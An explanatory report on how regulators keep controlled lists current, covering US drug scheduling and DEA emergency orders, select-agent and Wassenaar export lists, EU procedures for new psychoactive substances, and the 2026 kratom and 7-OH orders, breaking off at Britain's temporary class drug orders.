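# How regulators keep controlled lists current: drugs, pathogens, dual-use goods and the case of AI capabilities

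## What is a controlled list, and why does it fall behind?

A controlled list is a legal list of items that people may make, hold, sell or export only under restrictions. Governments use these lists for hazards they can name, such as addictive drugs, the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and lasers and electronics with both civilian and military uses. Because the hazards are named in advance, police, courts and traders can look up what the restrictions cover. But hazards change, and a list stays the same until an official amends it. Chemists make new drugs, biologists discover new viruses, and some sellers alter a product so that it no longer matches its entry. A list of dangerous capabilities used to control AI models would have the same problem.

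### What an entry does

Nearly all the obligations and penalties in the US federal drug statute depend on a substance's place on the list, according to *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress. Once a drug is listed, the companies, pharmacists and scientists who handle it must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records, secure their stock and admit inspectors. Anyone who makes or sells it outside that system risks a long prison sentence. Lists of pathogens and militarily useful goods work in much the same way, through registered laboratories and export licences.

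An item outside the list is usually lawful. In January 2025 neither kratom, a tree leaf with stimulant or sedative effects, nor the hallucinogenic herb *Salvia divinorum* was in the US federal schedules, although DEA had named both as drugs of concern. Unlisted drugs can still be restricted in other ways. A provision on "analogues" covers some that resemble listed drugs, medicines law separately forbids the sale of many unapproved drugs, and individual states may control substances that the federal government does not.

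A 1995 case shows how little the law can do without a controlled list. A microbiologist bought three vials of the bacterium that causes plague by mail order. At the time, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, people who sent or received dangerous pathogens within the country did not need a licence or registration and did not have to report the transfer. The man was convicted, but of mail and wire fraud, because he had misrepresented his reasons for the purchase.

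### Three regimes

Federal drug control in the United States grew piecemeal from the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914, as Congress added marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens to the narcotics it already regulated. In 1970 Congress replaced nearly all of these laws with the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules. People may lawfully handle drugs in Schedule I, the strictest, only in federally approved research. Congress wrote the original schedules, but DEA has made most changes since then, using power delegated by the Attorney General. DEA schedules a substance after finding that it has a potential for abuse and making findings on medical use and dependence, which decide the schedule.

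The plague case led Congress to regulate pathogens. A 1996 anti-terrorism law told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous organisms and toxins, which the law calls select agents, and to regulate their transfer. In October 2001, anthrax letters made 22 people ill and killed five (Federal Select Agent Program, *Bioterrorism*). Congress passed a second law in 2002, and the rules now cover possession and use as well as transfer. HHS, acting through CDC, keeps the list for human disease, and the Department of Agriculture keeps one for animals and plants. The criterion for the human list is the "potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety" (U.S. Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*). HHS must weigh the effect of exposure, contagiousness and the availability of treatments and vaccines, and both departments must review their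 lists at least every two years. The lists total 63 agents and toxins, according to a 2025 fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program. The program had 230 registered institutions in 2024, and every individual must pass an FBI check before working with an agent (Federal Select Agent Program, *About Us*).

Goods with military uses cross borders, so no single government can control them. During the Cold War, 17 allied countries coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist states through a committee named COCOM. They wound it up in March 1994 and, with Russia and others, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. According to the arrangement's *About Us* page, it began with 33 states and now has 42. They maintain a munitions list and a list of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, and they change either list only by consensus.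 Under the founding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), participating states "will control all items" on the two lists. But the controls get their legal force from each state's own laws, and each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. COCOM members could veto each other's proposed exports, but Wassenaar members cannot, as the Arms Control Association points out. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit group concerned with weapons of mass destruction, adds that the arrangement rests on no treaty and has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Here too, an unlisted item may still be controlled, since the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (2012) refer to a separate understanding on non-listed dual-use items.

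### Why the lists lag

Lists fall behind partly because sellers change their products. When a drug is scheduled, an illicit maker can offer a slightly different one, and the Congressional Research Service notes that even a close relative of a listed drug may fall outside the Act until somebody classifies it. An unlisted item that replaces a newly listed one is called a successor. There can be too many possible successors for an agency to assess one at a time. In February 2018 DEA temporarily placed a whole class of relatives of the opioid fentanyl in Schedule I, but it never started the permanent procedure for the class. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) suggests this is because the class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows the effects or medical value of many of them.

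Lists also fall behind when nobody is trying to evade them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added the Chapare and Lujo viruses to the select agent list after scientists had identified them. Similar gaps open when a pharmaceutical chemist makes a new compound in good faith, or when a firm's latest product exceeds the performance figure in an export entry. The holder of the new item has little reason to hide it in such cases, so the regulator mainly has to notice it and judge whether to control it. That judgment can be hard. Evans (2009), in the Oxford thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, argues that international export controls assume that governments can define the items they want to control, and treats dual-use technology as a central problem for that assumption.

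Procedure adds its own delay. Officials need evidence, the public gets a chance to comment, and other departments or other states may have to consent. Even a procedure designed to be fast can stall. On 14 June 2024, DEA wrote to the health department, HHS, that it intended to use its temporary power to list bromazolam, a sedative. HHS replied two weeks later, but DEA didn't publish the order until March 2026, some 21 months after its letter, so the wait for HHS doesn't explain most of the delay. Further delay follows a decision. US states that want to match a new federal listing often have to run their own scheduling process. The 42 Wassenaar states agreed their latest lists in December 2025, but the Wassenaar Arrangement notes in the current *Control Lists* that the date of effect may vary from one state to the next.

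The remedy depends on why a list has fallen behind. A shorter procedure helps with a newly discovered virus, because the virus will not change in response to being listed. If a seller can redesign a product in weeks, a shorter procedure may only speed up the cycle of listing and redesign.

### The ordinary route for an American drug

The standard procedure for adding a drug to the schedules is the baseline against which every faster route makes sense. Congress set it out in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024). The Attorney General, in practice DEA, can begin on his own motion, at the request of HHS, or on the petition of any interested party. DEA gathers data and must then ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, a job that HHS has handed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both sides work from eight factors:

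1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect, if known;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. its history and current pattern of abuse;
5. the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
6. any risk to public health;
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

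DEA considers all eight factors. HHS evaluates factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, plus the scientific or medical side of the other three. Its findings on science and medicine bind DEA, and if it recommends against control, DEA may not list the drug. If HHS favours control, DEA must still decide whether the data as a whole are substantial evidence of a potential for abuse. If they are, DEA publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, offers interested parties a hearing on the record, makes its findings and issues a final rule. A court can review the rule, but must accept DEA's findings of fact where substantial evidence supports them.

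The Congressional Research Service estimates that this process takes months or years, and two features of the text help explain why. First, Factors 4 and 5 concern how people have abused the drug, how widely and for how long, and a drug that reached the market last month has hardly any record under either. Some of the evidence therefore comes into being only through the harm that the listing is supposed to prevent. Second, HHS must reply "within a reasonable time", with no fixed number of days. Congress did set a deadline for newly approved medicines. When HHS recommends placing one in Schedules II to V, DEA has 90 days from the recommendation or the approval, whichever comes later, to issue an interim rule. A newly approved medicine has a manufacturer waiting to sell it, while no lawful business is waiting for an illicit drug to be listed.

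The slow steps are safeguards, because the binding HHS evaluation keeps DEA, a law enforcement agency, from overruling medical judgment, and the hearing lets a manufacturer or researcher show that the agency has the science wrong. Most faster routes drop or postpone one of these checks. For example, DEA can use the temporary power Congress gave it in 1984 without a binding HHS evaluation. Congress can skip every step by listing a substance in a statute, even if the substance does not meet the Act's criteria.

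### Four tests for an updating method

Listing lag, the time from the first detection of a hazard to the date its control takes effect, is the most visible measure of a regime's speed. It can mislead, because a country that rarely tests seized drugs will detect a new one late and may then report a short lag.

Listing an item quickly doesn't ensure that its successors will be covered, so a separate test is whether the existing entry already applies to a replacement or the regulator has to start again. DEA's 2018 order on fentanyl relatives did well on this test. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains that DEA put the substances in Schedule I based on their chemical structure, so a new member of the class was controlled without its own entry.

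Another consideration is how readily an item comes off the list when the original judgment proves wrong. In 1985 DEA temporarily listed two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. The control expired in 1986, and DEA came to regard both substances as "essentially inactive". Yet their entry stayed in the printed federal regulations until June 2010, 24 years after the control expired, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some states have had their own controls on both. The outdated entry probably did little harm, but the episode suggests that regulators are under little pressure to remove such entries.

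The last test is how much a listing would slow or stop legitimate research, medical treatment and trade. The two select agent statutes differ on whether regulators must consider harm to research. *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, in the U.S. Code, requires the Department of Agriculture to consider whether a listing would substantially harm research into the disease the agent causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The statute for human pathogens does not require HHS to consider this, though HHS may add criteria of its own and must provide for the "appropriate availability" of agents for research.

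The four tests conflict with one another, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a regulator lists drugs one name at a time and takes six months to control a drug after detecting it. Sellers bring out a successor two months after each listing, and the regulator detects it at once. Each cycle then lasts eight months, and a lawful version is on sale for six of them, or 75% of the time. If an emergency power cuts the regulator's lag to three months, the cycle shortens to five months, and a lawful version is on sale for three of them, or 60% of the time. Halving the lag therefore lowers the lawful share by only 15 percentage points, and it raises the number of new drugs reaching users from 1.5 to 2.4 a year.

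The regulator then lists the whole chemical family instead, 300 compounds in all. Any successor from that family is now illegal on the day it appears, so the new entry does much better on lag and coverage. But a hospital laboratory had been testing five of the 300 as painkillers, and it now needs registrations and secure storage before it can continue. Perhaps 40 of the others have no effect on people. The regulator needs data to remove those 40, and the people best placed to supply it are the researchers whose work the entry has just slowed. An expiry date would force the regulator to review the entry, but sellers would also know how long to wait.

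## How do agencies find out about a new drug?

An agency usually learns of a new drug when a laboratory finds an unfamiliar compound in a seized powder or a poisoned patient's blood. This takes longer than in the previous section, where the hypothetical regulator detected each new drug at once. The European Union's system is the easiest to follow because its law sets out the steps from a laboratory's finding to a legal control, with deadlines for most of them.

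### From a laboratory to a European control

The EU has run an early warning system for new psychoactive substances since 1997. These are drugs sold for their effects that are not, or were not until recently, under international control. A laboratory that identifies one tells its national focal point, the authority that reports on drugs for that member state. The focal point informs the EU Drugs Agency (EUDA), known until 2024 as the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction. If the substance is new to Europe, EUDA formally notifies the whole network on behalf of the country that found it. The notification does not make the substance illegal, but EUDA monitors it from then on.

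Agencies must make a further judgment before they control a drug. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2101* (2017) requires the agency to write an initial report if the agency, the European Commission or a majority of member states thinks the substance may pose health or social risks across the Union. The agency asks the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contains the substance, and Europol, the EU police agency, whether criminal groups make or sell it. The Commission uses the report to decide whether to request a full risk assessment by the agency's Scientific Committee. The committee looks at toxicity, dependence, the extent of use, social harm and any industrial or scientific uses. It doesn't assess authorised medicines or medicines in clinical trials, and normally doesn't assess a substance once experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) have published a review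 and recommendation on it.

The Commission then decides whether to add the substance to a list annexed to the EU's law on drug trafficking. *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017) requires it to consider whether use and availability are significant and whether the harm to health is life-threatening, a term that includes severe disease or impairment. The Commission adds the substance by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, objects. Member states must then apply their trafficking offences to the substance. They may also ban it themselves before the EU acts.

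Both 2017 laws applied from November 2018, replacing the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2005), which had come under strain. The European Parliament's *Combatting drugs* (2011) summarises a Commission review that found a sharp rise in the number and variety of new substances.

| Step | 2005 Decision | 2017 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Member states supply details | 6 weeks from notification | 2 weeks from a request |
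| First report | 4 weeks after the details arrive | 5 weeks after the agency's requests to other EU bodies |
| Call for a risk assessment | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Risk assessment | 12 weeks | 6 weeks, extendable |
| Commission's decision | 6 weeks to propose control or explain why not | Control "without undue delay"; 6 weeks to explain a refusal |
| Political approval | Council vote, no deadline | 2 months to object, extendable by 2 |
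| National law | 1 year | 6 months |

The fixed periods up to the end of the risk assessment total 26 weeks under the 2005 Decision and 13 weeks under the 2017 laws. Before 2018, EU-wide control began only after a qualified majority of governments voted for it, and they had no deadline. Now control goes ahead unless Parliament or the Council stops it in time.

The European Union moved the reporting and assessment steps into a new regulation in 2024 but kept the same deadlines. Neither the old nor the new rules set a deadline for deciding whether a substance warrants an initial report. The first deadline for the report starts when the agency requests information, which can be years after the notification.

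### How many substances reach a decision

At the end of 2019 the agency was monitoring around 790 new psychoactive substances, according to the review *New Psychoactive Substances*, more than twice the number controlled under the UN drug conventions. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,050 by the end of 2025. Fifty of those were first reported that year, about one a week. During 2024, laboratories found about 400 older ones on the market. In 2025 the Scientific Committee assessed three substances, all of them synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants. The Commission's controls on all three took effect in January 2026.

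The EU's own list has always been short. In 2017 it held 19 substances, from decisions going back to 1999, and the three cathinones became entries 22 to 24. Other monitored substances may still be illegal, because the UN conventions cover some and national laws cover others. But the list's size shows that the agency and the Commission pick a few cases from a very large pool, at the step that has no deadline.

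### One stimulant, from 2014 to 2026

The stimulant 2-MMC was one of the three. EUDA (2025) dates the drug's formal notification, on behalf of Sweden, to 8 May 2014. The Scientific Committee assessed it on 20 and 21 May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) gives the rest of the timetable. The agency sent its report on 27 May 2025, and the Commission adopted the control 20 weeks later, on 14 October. The directive was published on 23 December, after the period for objections had ended. The control took effect on 12 January 2026, and member states had until 12 July to change their laws. The process took 12 years and two months from notification to the July deadline, and 11 of those years passed before the committee met.

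That figure exaggerates the failure, since 2-MMC was rare for most of those years. Member states reported 2,196 cases between 2013 and 2024, of which 1,902, involving 45.7 tonnes, came from 2022 to 2024. In 2015 the drug might well have failed the test of significant use. If 2022 is the fairer starting point, about three years passed before the assessment. By the time the Commission acted, 21 member states had already controlled 2-MMC under their own laws. For those countries, the main benefit of EU control was easier cross-border cooperation between police and courts, which is also the reason the Commission gave.

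After eleven years, the Commission acknowledged that there was still little information on acute toxicity and that nobody had studied the potential for dependence. It knew of eight deaths with confirmed exposure to 2-MMC, and no deaths or confirmed poisonings for 4-BMC, another of the three drugs. It relied on the quantities seized and on the drugs' resemblance to stimulants already under control. If that was enough in 2025, it's hard to see why the agency and the Commission needed to wait for much more than the rise in seizures.

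### The international route

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has run its own monitoring scheme, the Early Warning Advisory, since 2013. Governments and laboratories report to it voluntarily, and the scheme has no power to place substances under control. That process begins when a government or WHO notifies the UN that a substance may need control. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, votes on it, normally at its annual session in March. Listing a substance requires a simple majority under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs and a two-thirds majority under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances. A listing under the 1971 convention becomes fully binding 180 days after the UN tells governments of the decision. EU law treats any substance listed under either convention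 as a drug without a separate European Commission act.

Laboratories first identified HHC, a compound with effects like those of cannabis, in Europe in 2022. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control it in March 2025, and the EUDA gives December 2025 as the date of international control. Control therefore came more than three years after the first identification and about nine months after the vote.

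*Neuropharmacology of New Psychoactive Substances (NPS)*, a 2016 review, noted that the UN bodies had examined only a small number of these substances. The UN bodies had not yet assessed 2-MMC or the other two cathinones when the EU controlled them. *A review of synthetic cathinones emerging in recent years (2019–2022)* suggests that the lack of international agreement on legal control may help explain why such drugs remain on sale.

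### Where American agencies look

In the United States, DEA gathers test results from state and local crime laboratories through its National Forensic Laboratory Information System. These results help fill the gaps in the eight-factor analysis, particularly on the history and extent of abuse. Medical examiners and coroners order toxicology tests after suspected overdose deaths. NPS Discovery is a programme of the non-profit Center for Forensic Science Research and Education in Pennsylvania. It tests drug samples and blood from overdose cases for new compounds, and publishes reports and alerts on what it finds.

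Hospitals and other laboratories can use an alert from NPS Discovery to look for a new drug, but the alert doesn't oblige DEA to start scheduling it. DEA decides when to start both emergency and ordinary listings, and it can then be slow to finish, as with bromazolam.

### What the systems miss

Laboratories usually confirm a drug's identity by comparing it with a reference standard, a pure sample of the known compound. If the drug has only just appeared, there may be no such sample to buy. A well-equipped laboratory can work out the structure by other means, but a smaller one may report an unknown substance or nothing. The 2016 review found that many laboratories lacked both the equipment and the knowledge to identify new drugs. The problem persists, and EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2025* (2025) describes improving Europe's ability to identify new substances as "essential".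 The agency is building a network of forensic and toxicology laboratories to do this, and each member state may appoint up to three.

Deaths are a weak source for a similar reason, because toxicologists rarely find a drug they don't test for. Laboratories have detected NEP, the third of the cathinones, in 25 member states, but all 63 deaths with confirmed exposure came from six of them. Some of that gap may reflect differences in use, but some is probably due to missing tests. For 2-MMC, member states reported one non-fatal poisoning with confirmed exposure and 40 with only suspected or probable exposure. Patients can't always say what they took, since sellers have increasingly passed off NEP as 3-MMC, a different cathinone.

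Reporting is also uneven between countries. Of the first 14 substances in EUDA's table of notifications for 2025, six came from Germany, three from Sweden, and the other five from France, Finland, Slovenia and Denmark. The sample is small, and large markets probably turn up more drugs, but a country with few specialised laboratories would report few new drugs whatever its residents were taking. EU law requires member states to share information "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. EUDA warns that local trends, such as the use of the cathinone alpha-PHiP, can do serious harm before health agencies notice them.

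A Swedish project that tested poisoned patients for new drugs provides a partial outside check on the EU system. *Drug trends and harm related to new psychoactive substances (NPS) in Sweden* reports 88 new or uncommon drugs that first appeared in the project's cases between 2010 and 2013. Member states notified the EU of 74 of them (84%) at some point. Some of the other 14 may have been older drugs that never qualified as new, so the system's coverage was probably higher than 84%. But notification could be slow. Member states notified the EU of the drugs that first appeared in the 2012 cases between 2004 and 2015, so at least one drug reached a Swedish patient about three years before the EU was notified.

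### Is the delay in detection or in the decision?

Five substances have published dates at both ends, which allows a rough measure of the lag.

| Substance | First date in Europe | EU or UN control | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-IT, a stimulant | 2012, in Swedish patients | October 2015 | about 3.5 years |
| HHC | 2022, first identification | December 2025 | 3 to 4 years |
| 2-MMC | May 2014, notification | January 2026 | 11 years 8 months |
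| NEP | March 2014, notification | January 2026 | 11 years 10 months |
| 4-BMC | 2011 or earlier, on the market | January 2026 | at least 14 years |

The median is 11 years and eight months, but it isn't a reliable guide to the typical time because the Commission dealt with three of the five in a single act, the starting dates are of different kinds, and the calculation leaves out the hundreds of substances that have never reached an EU or UN decision. A proper estimate would follow every substance notified in a given year, including those still uncontrolled, and would count national bans.

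Even so, in each of these cases somebody in Europe had identified the drug years before the control took effect. The harm from waiting is visible with 5-IT, which appeared in Sweden more than three years before the EU acted and which the Swedish project links to at least 15 deaths. For drugs that laboratories have already found, most of the delay seems to come before anyone decides to open a case. The formal steps after that are much shorter, taking about eight months for 2-MMC from the committee's meeting to the date the control took effect.

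This evidence can't rule out long delays in detection, because it doesn't include drugs that no laboratory has identified. Such delays matter most with very potent opioids, which can kill people before there are enough seizures to show a trend. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five member states reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines, a recently emerged family of opioids. Faster scheduling would do little for users in the first weeks of such an outbreak, but a warning could help them. In 2025, EUDA launched a European Drug Alert System, under which focal points must report serious risks immediately and the agency can warn national authorities without waiting for a decision on control.

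## How fast can a drug be listed in an emergency?

Under its temporary scheduling power (21 U.S.C. 811(h)), DEA must wait at least 30 days after public notice before it can control a drug. In five cases since 2017, it took between 39 and 156 days after giving notice, and it had sometimes spent far longer deciding to give notice.

### The steps

Before listing a drug in an emergency, DEA must find that doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety". DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an order on three kratom-related opioids, sets out the three factors the agency must consider, out of the usual eight. These are the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health (factors 4, 5 and 6), including any evidence of diversion from lawful supply or of clandestine import, manufacture or distribution. DEA does not have to assess the drug's pharmacology,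 its potential for dependence or whether doctors accept any medical use for it.

DEA must also notify HHS in writing and consider its comments, though they are not binding in an emergency listing. HHS usually says whether anyone has an approved medicine or a registered clinical trial that uses the substance, and whether it objects to the listing.

Next, DEA publishes a notice of intent, with its reasons, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling*, an order can't take effect until 30 days after both the notice and the letter to HHS. These periods can overlap, so the legal minimum is 30 days. The notice sets only an earliest date for the order. In June, for example, DEA (2026) gave notice that its order on the opioid O-desmethyltramadol would appear "on or after" 24 July.

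An emergency order can put a drug only in Schedule I, the strictest American schedule. That was an odd fit for the sedative bromazolam, which the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in March 2024 to place in Schedule IV of the 1971 convention, the loosest of that treaty's four schedules. DEA cited the treaty obligation when it used its emergency power to list the drug two years later.

An emergency order lasts two years, and DEA may extend it by a year if it has begun the ordinary procedure. The original limits were one year plus a six-month extension, according to an older DEA text that the drug policy site DRCNet reproduces. Congress lengthened them in 2012.

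### Who can challenge an order

Under the statute, a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". The Supreme Court examined that rule in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby faced charges of making a stimulant known as Euphoria, which DEA had temporarily placed in Schedule I. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given the Attorney General its power to define crimes, and that the bar on review made this worse.

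The Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Justice O'Connor wrote that the imminent-hazard finding, the three factors and the notice requirements meaningfully limit the Attorney General's discretion. The Court did not decide whether criminal rules need more guidance from Congress than other rules, because it thought this statute would be valid either way. It also accepted that the Attorney General could delegate the power to DEA.

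The Court read the bar on judicial review as only postponing it. Once DEA makes a listing permanent, anyone it harms can challenge it in court. Before then, a defendant can attack the temporary order as a defence to a criminal charge. Justice Marshall, concurring with Justice Blackmun, called the availability of that defence essential to the result.

The ruling leaves law-abiding people with the least access to a court. A manufacturer who believes DEA has misjudged a substance can stop selling it and wait up to three years, or keep selling it and raise the objection if prosecuted. Researchers and patients face the same choice. DEA can therefore list a drug quickly because the law limits who can object, as well as how much evidence the agency needs.

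### How long DEA takes

In 1985, DEA used its emergency power almost as fast as the law allows. For each of seven substances it controlled that year, including MDMA, DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists one publication date and an effective date 31 to 33 days later. Recent cases have taken longer.

| Substance | Notice published | Order in effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl relatives, as a class | 29 December 2017 | 6 February 2018 | 39 |
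| Seven nitazenes, a family of potent opioids | 26 June 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 111 |
| Bromazolam | 15 December 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 91 |
| Three kratom-related opioids | 6 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 51 |
| 7-OH, the kratom opioid behind them | 6 July 2026 | 9 December 2026 (scheduled) | 156 |

The median is 91 days, about three times the 30-day legal minimum. Five cases are too few to establish a typical time, but they show that the minimum rarely causes DEA's delays.

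The longer delays can come before the notice, when no deadline applies. For bromazolam, 18 of the 21 months between DEA's first letter to HHS and its order came before the notice. By June 2025 HHS's first reply was a year old, and DEA asked for an updated one. Police had first encountered the drug in the United States in 2016, though it stayed rare until 2021. DEA's toxicology programme then detected it in 259 overdose cases up to February 2026, 201 of them fatal. Most of those cases also involved fentanyl, so bromazolam alone did not cause all the deaths.

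### What happens to temporary listings

DEA has made at least 18 emergency orders with known dates since 1984, covering 37 named substances and one class. These include the six orders since 2015 that DEA (2017) counted against nine relatives of fentanyl. The real total is higher because this count leaves out most of DEA's orders against synthetic cannabinoids and cathinones in the 2010s.

In the cases that are easiest to follow, temporary control usually became permanent. Of nine substances that DEA temporarily listed in 1985, seven are now permanently in Schedule I. The other two are benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, the inactive relatives of fentanyl whose controls lapsed in 1986. DEA also made its control of Euphoria permanent before the Toubys' case reached the Supreme Court.

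Temporary listings have often lasted close to the full three years. DEA temporarily listed the synthetic cannabinoid FUB-144 on 16 April 2019, extended the control in 2021, and made it permanent on 7 April 2022, nine days before the extension would have run out (DEA's *Scheduling Actions*). Five relatives of bromazolam that DEA listed in July 2023 were still under temporary control in March 2026. The deadline seems to force DEA to finish its work, but gives it little reason to finish early. Congress made the fentanyl-class listing permanent by statute in July 2025.

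DEA has also dropped a proposal before making an order, most visibly with kratom.

### Kratom in 2016

Kratom leaves contain a good deal of mitragynine, which acts on the same brain receptors as opioids, and traces of a stronger compound, 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH). On 6 May 2016, DEA told HHS that it intended to list both. HHS replied 12 days later that it had no objection (DEA), and DEA published its notice at the end of August.

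Because the leaf naturally contains mitragynine, the listing would have made ordinary kratom a Schedule I drug. Users and sellers protested in large numbers, and DEA withdrew the notice that October. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to their comments. The health department had not objected, so the 30 days of public notice were the only effective check on the listing.

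### The 2026 orders

Companies later began selling tablets, gummies and drinks that contained concentrated 7-OH. In June 2025 FDA sent warning letters to seven of them, and in July HHS recommended that DEA list certain 7-OH products, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date for Above-Threshold 7-OH and MGPI Controls* (2026). By then companies were also selling products with stronger related compounds, first mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI) in 2024 and then MGM-15 in 2025.

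On 15 December 2025 DEA wrote to HHS about MGPI, MGM-15 and a third relative, MGM-16. HHS replied 36 days later that it had no objection. DEA completed its analysis in May and published two notices on 6 July 2026, one for the three relatives and one for 7-OH. It proposed to control 7-OH only above set concentrations, which would leave the plant lawful. The order on the three relatives took effect on 26 August, 51 days after the notice and 254 days after the letter to HHS.

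Vince Sanders, whose company CBD American Shaman claims to make most of the country's MGPI products, said his staff destroyed $10 million worth of stock that week. But KCUR's *Kansas City kratom company destroys $10 million in products after DEA crackdown* (2026) reports that the company's best-selling products contained 7-OH, which federal law still did not list. The company had already stopped selling those products in Missouri under an agreement with the state's attorney general.

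The 7-OH order took longer mainly because the compound occurs naturally in the kratom plant. HHS asked the public for evidence on where to set the threshold, and its *Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I* (2026) extended the deadline from 31 July to 10 September. HHS revised its advice on 8 October, and the Justice Department announced new notices the next day. These restarted the 30-day waiting period, so DEA could not issue a new order until 13 November. On 4 December the department announced the orders, which were due to be published and take effect on 9 December. As of 5 December they had not been published.

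Poison centres recorded 901 7-OH exposure cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 593 in all of 2025, though better recognition and reporting may explain part of the rise (STL.News, 2026). In July 2025, HHS wanted DEA to list 7-OH, but the drug was still outside the federal schedules 16 months later, by which time DEA had controlled its less common relatives.

### Listing a drug before anyone sells it

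When DEA gave notice in July, it had found no consumer sales of MGM-16, but it had found a website advertising the substance for future sale. DEA argued that leaving it out would create "a regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit". The listing lag for MGM-16 was therefore zero or negative, which is rare for a list that names its entries individually.

The legal basis is less secure. Two of the three factors concern abuse that has already occurred, and MGM-16 had no record of consumer abuse. DEA relied on its potency, its similarity to the other two compounds and the advertisement. That reasoning fits the purpose of the power, since the hazard was plausibly about to arrive. But it could also justify listing any potent compound from a research paper once a seller mentions it. Under *Touby*, a defendant could ask a court to decide whether such a compound poses an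 imminent hazard, but probably only after somebody had made or sold it.

### When a plant contains the listed drug

The August order covered MGPI in any amount, on the view that companies manufactured it and the kratom plant did not produce it. But laboratories had reported traces in some botanical products. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the scientific literature had not established that MGPI occurs naturally in kratom, and that processing, storage or testing conditions might account for the traces. Ericson reports in *Feds schedule Kratom derivatives as opioids* that the department promised not to enforce the order against incidental traces in ordinary kratom. The order still covered those traces, so sellers of ordinary leaf had to rely on that promise.

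The American Kratom Association, a trade group, sued DEA straight away. According to Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares*, it asked a federal judge in Washington to find that the order should not apply to compounds that occur naturally in the leaf. The group may have focused on what the order covers to get around the bar on reviewing the order itself.

HHS's October advice replaced the total ban on MGPI with a limit that also applies to 7-OH. A product falls under Schedule I if it has more than 1 milligram of the two compounds combined per gram of solid or millilitre of liquid. It is also controlled if it has less than 100 times as much mitragynine as the two compounds combined. HHS wanted to separate deliberately strengthened products from those whose chemistry resembles the plant's, according to the Justice Department release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer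 (2026) reprinted.

A range of critics called the new limits too loose. *Eight GOP Senators Challenge Trump's DEA Over Potent Opioid Loophole* (RadarOnline, 2026) reports a letter in which the senators objected that DEA had doubled the 7-OH limit from 0.05% to 0.1%. Those figures are correct for solids, but they don't reflect the ratio rule. Under that rule, a hypothetical powder with 15 milligrams of mitragynine per gram could contain at most 0.15 milligrams of 7-OH and MGPI combined per gram, less than a third of July's percentage limit for 7-OH alone. The new rule is looser than July's limit only for products with more than 50 milligrams of mitragynine per gram, most of which would be concentrated extracts.

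The new rule is looser on MGPI than the August order, which allowed none at any concentration. Amar Chittiboyina, a chemist whose research HHS cited, told the *New York Times* that his team had found about two parts per million in eight liquid products, and that the new limit could be up to 500 times higher. According to High Times' *The Kratom Conundrum*, which summarises the newspaper's investigation, the change followed industry lobbying and about $2.9 million in Republican donations from a kratom executive and his wife. HHS denies that donations or litigation influenced its advice. The trade group says the newspaper did not adequately explain the ratio rule.

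Restarting the process also moved the expiry of MGPI's temporary control from 26 August 2028 to 9 December 2028. MGPI could therefore be under temporary control for more than 27 months before DEA needs an extension, although a single order can last only 24 months.

Listing a purely synthetic drug by name raises few of these difficulties. If the substance also occurs in a lawful product, the regulator needs to know how much is normal, which takes measurements that the three-factor test does not require. DEA saved time in August by listing MGPI without a threshold, but then had to repeat the notice and order process to add one. Its July plan for 7-OH included a threshold from the start, and the public still disputed where to set it.

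### Britain's temporary class drug orders

The United Kingdom created a similar power in 2011 by amending its Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The Home Secretary may place a substance under temporary control if people are misusing it, or are likely to, and the misuse could have harmful effects. The government must first take advice from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a statutory body of independent experts, or act on the council's own recommendation. Under a working protocol, the council aims to respond within 20 working days.

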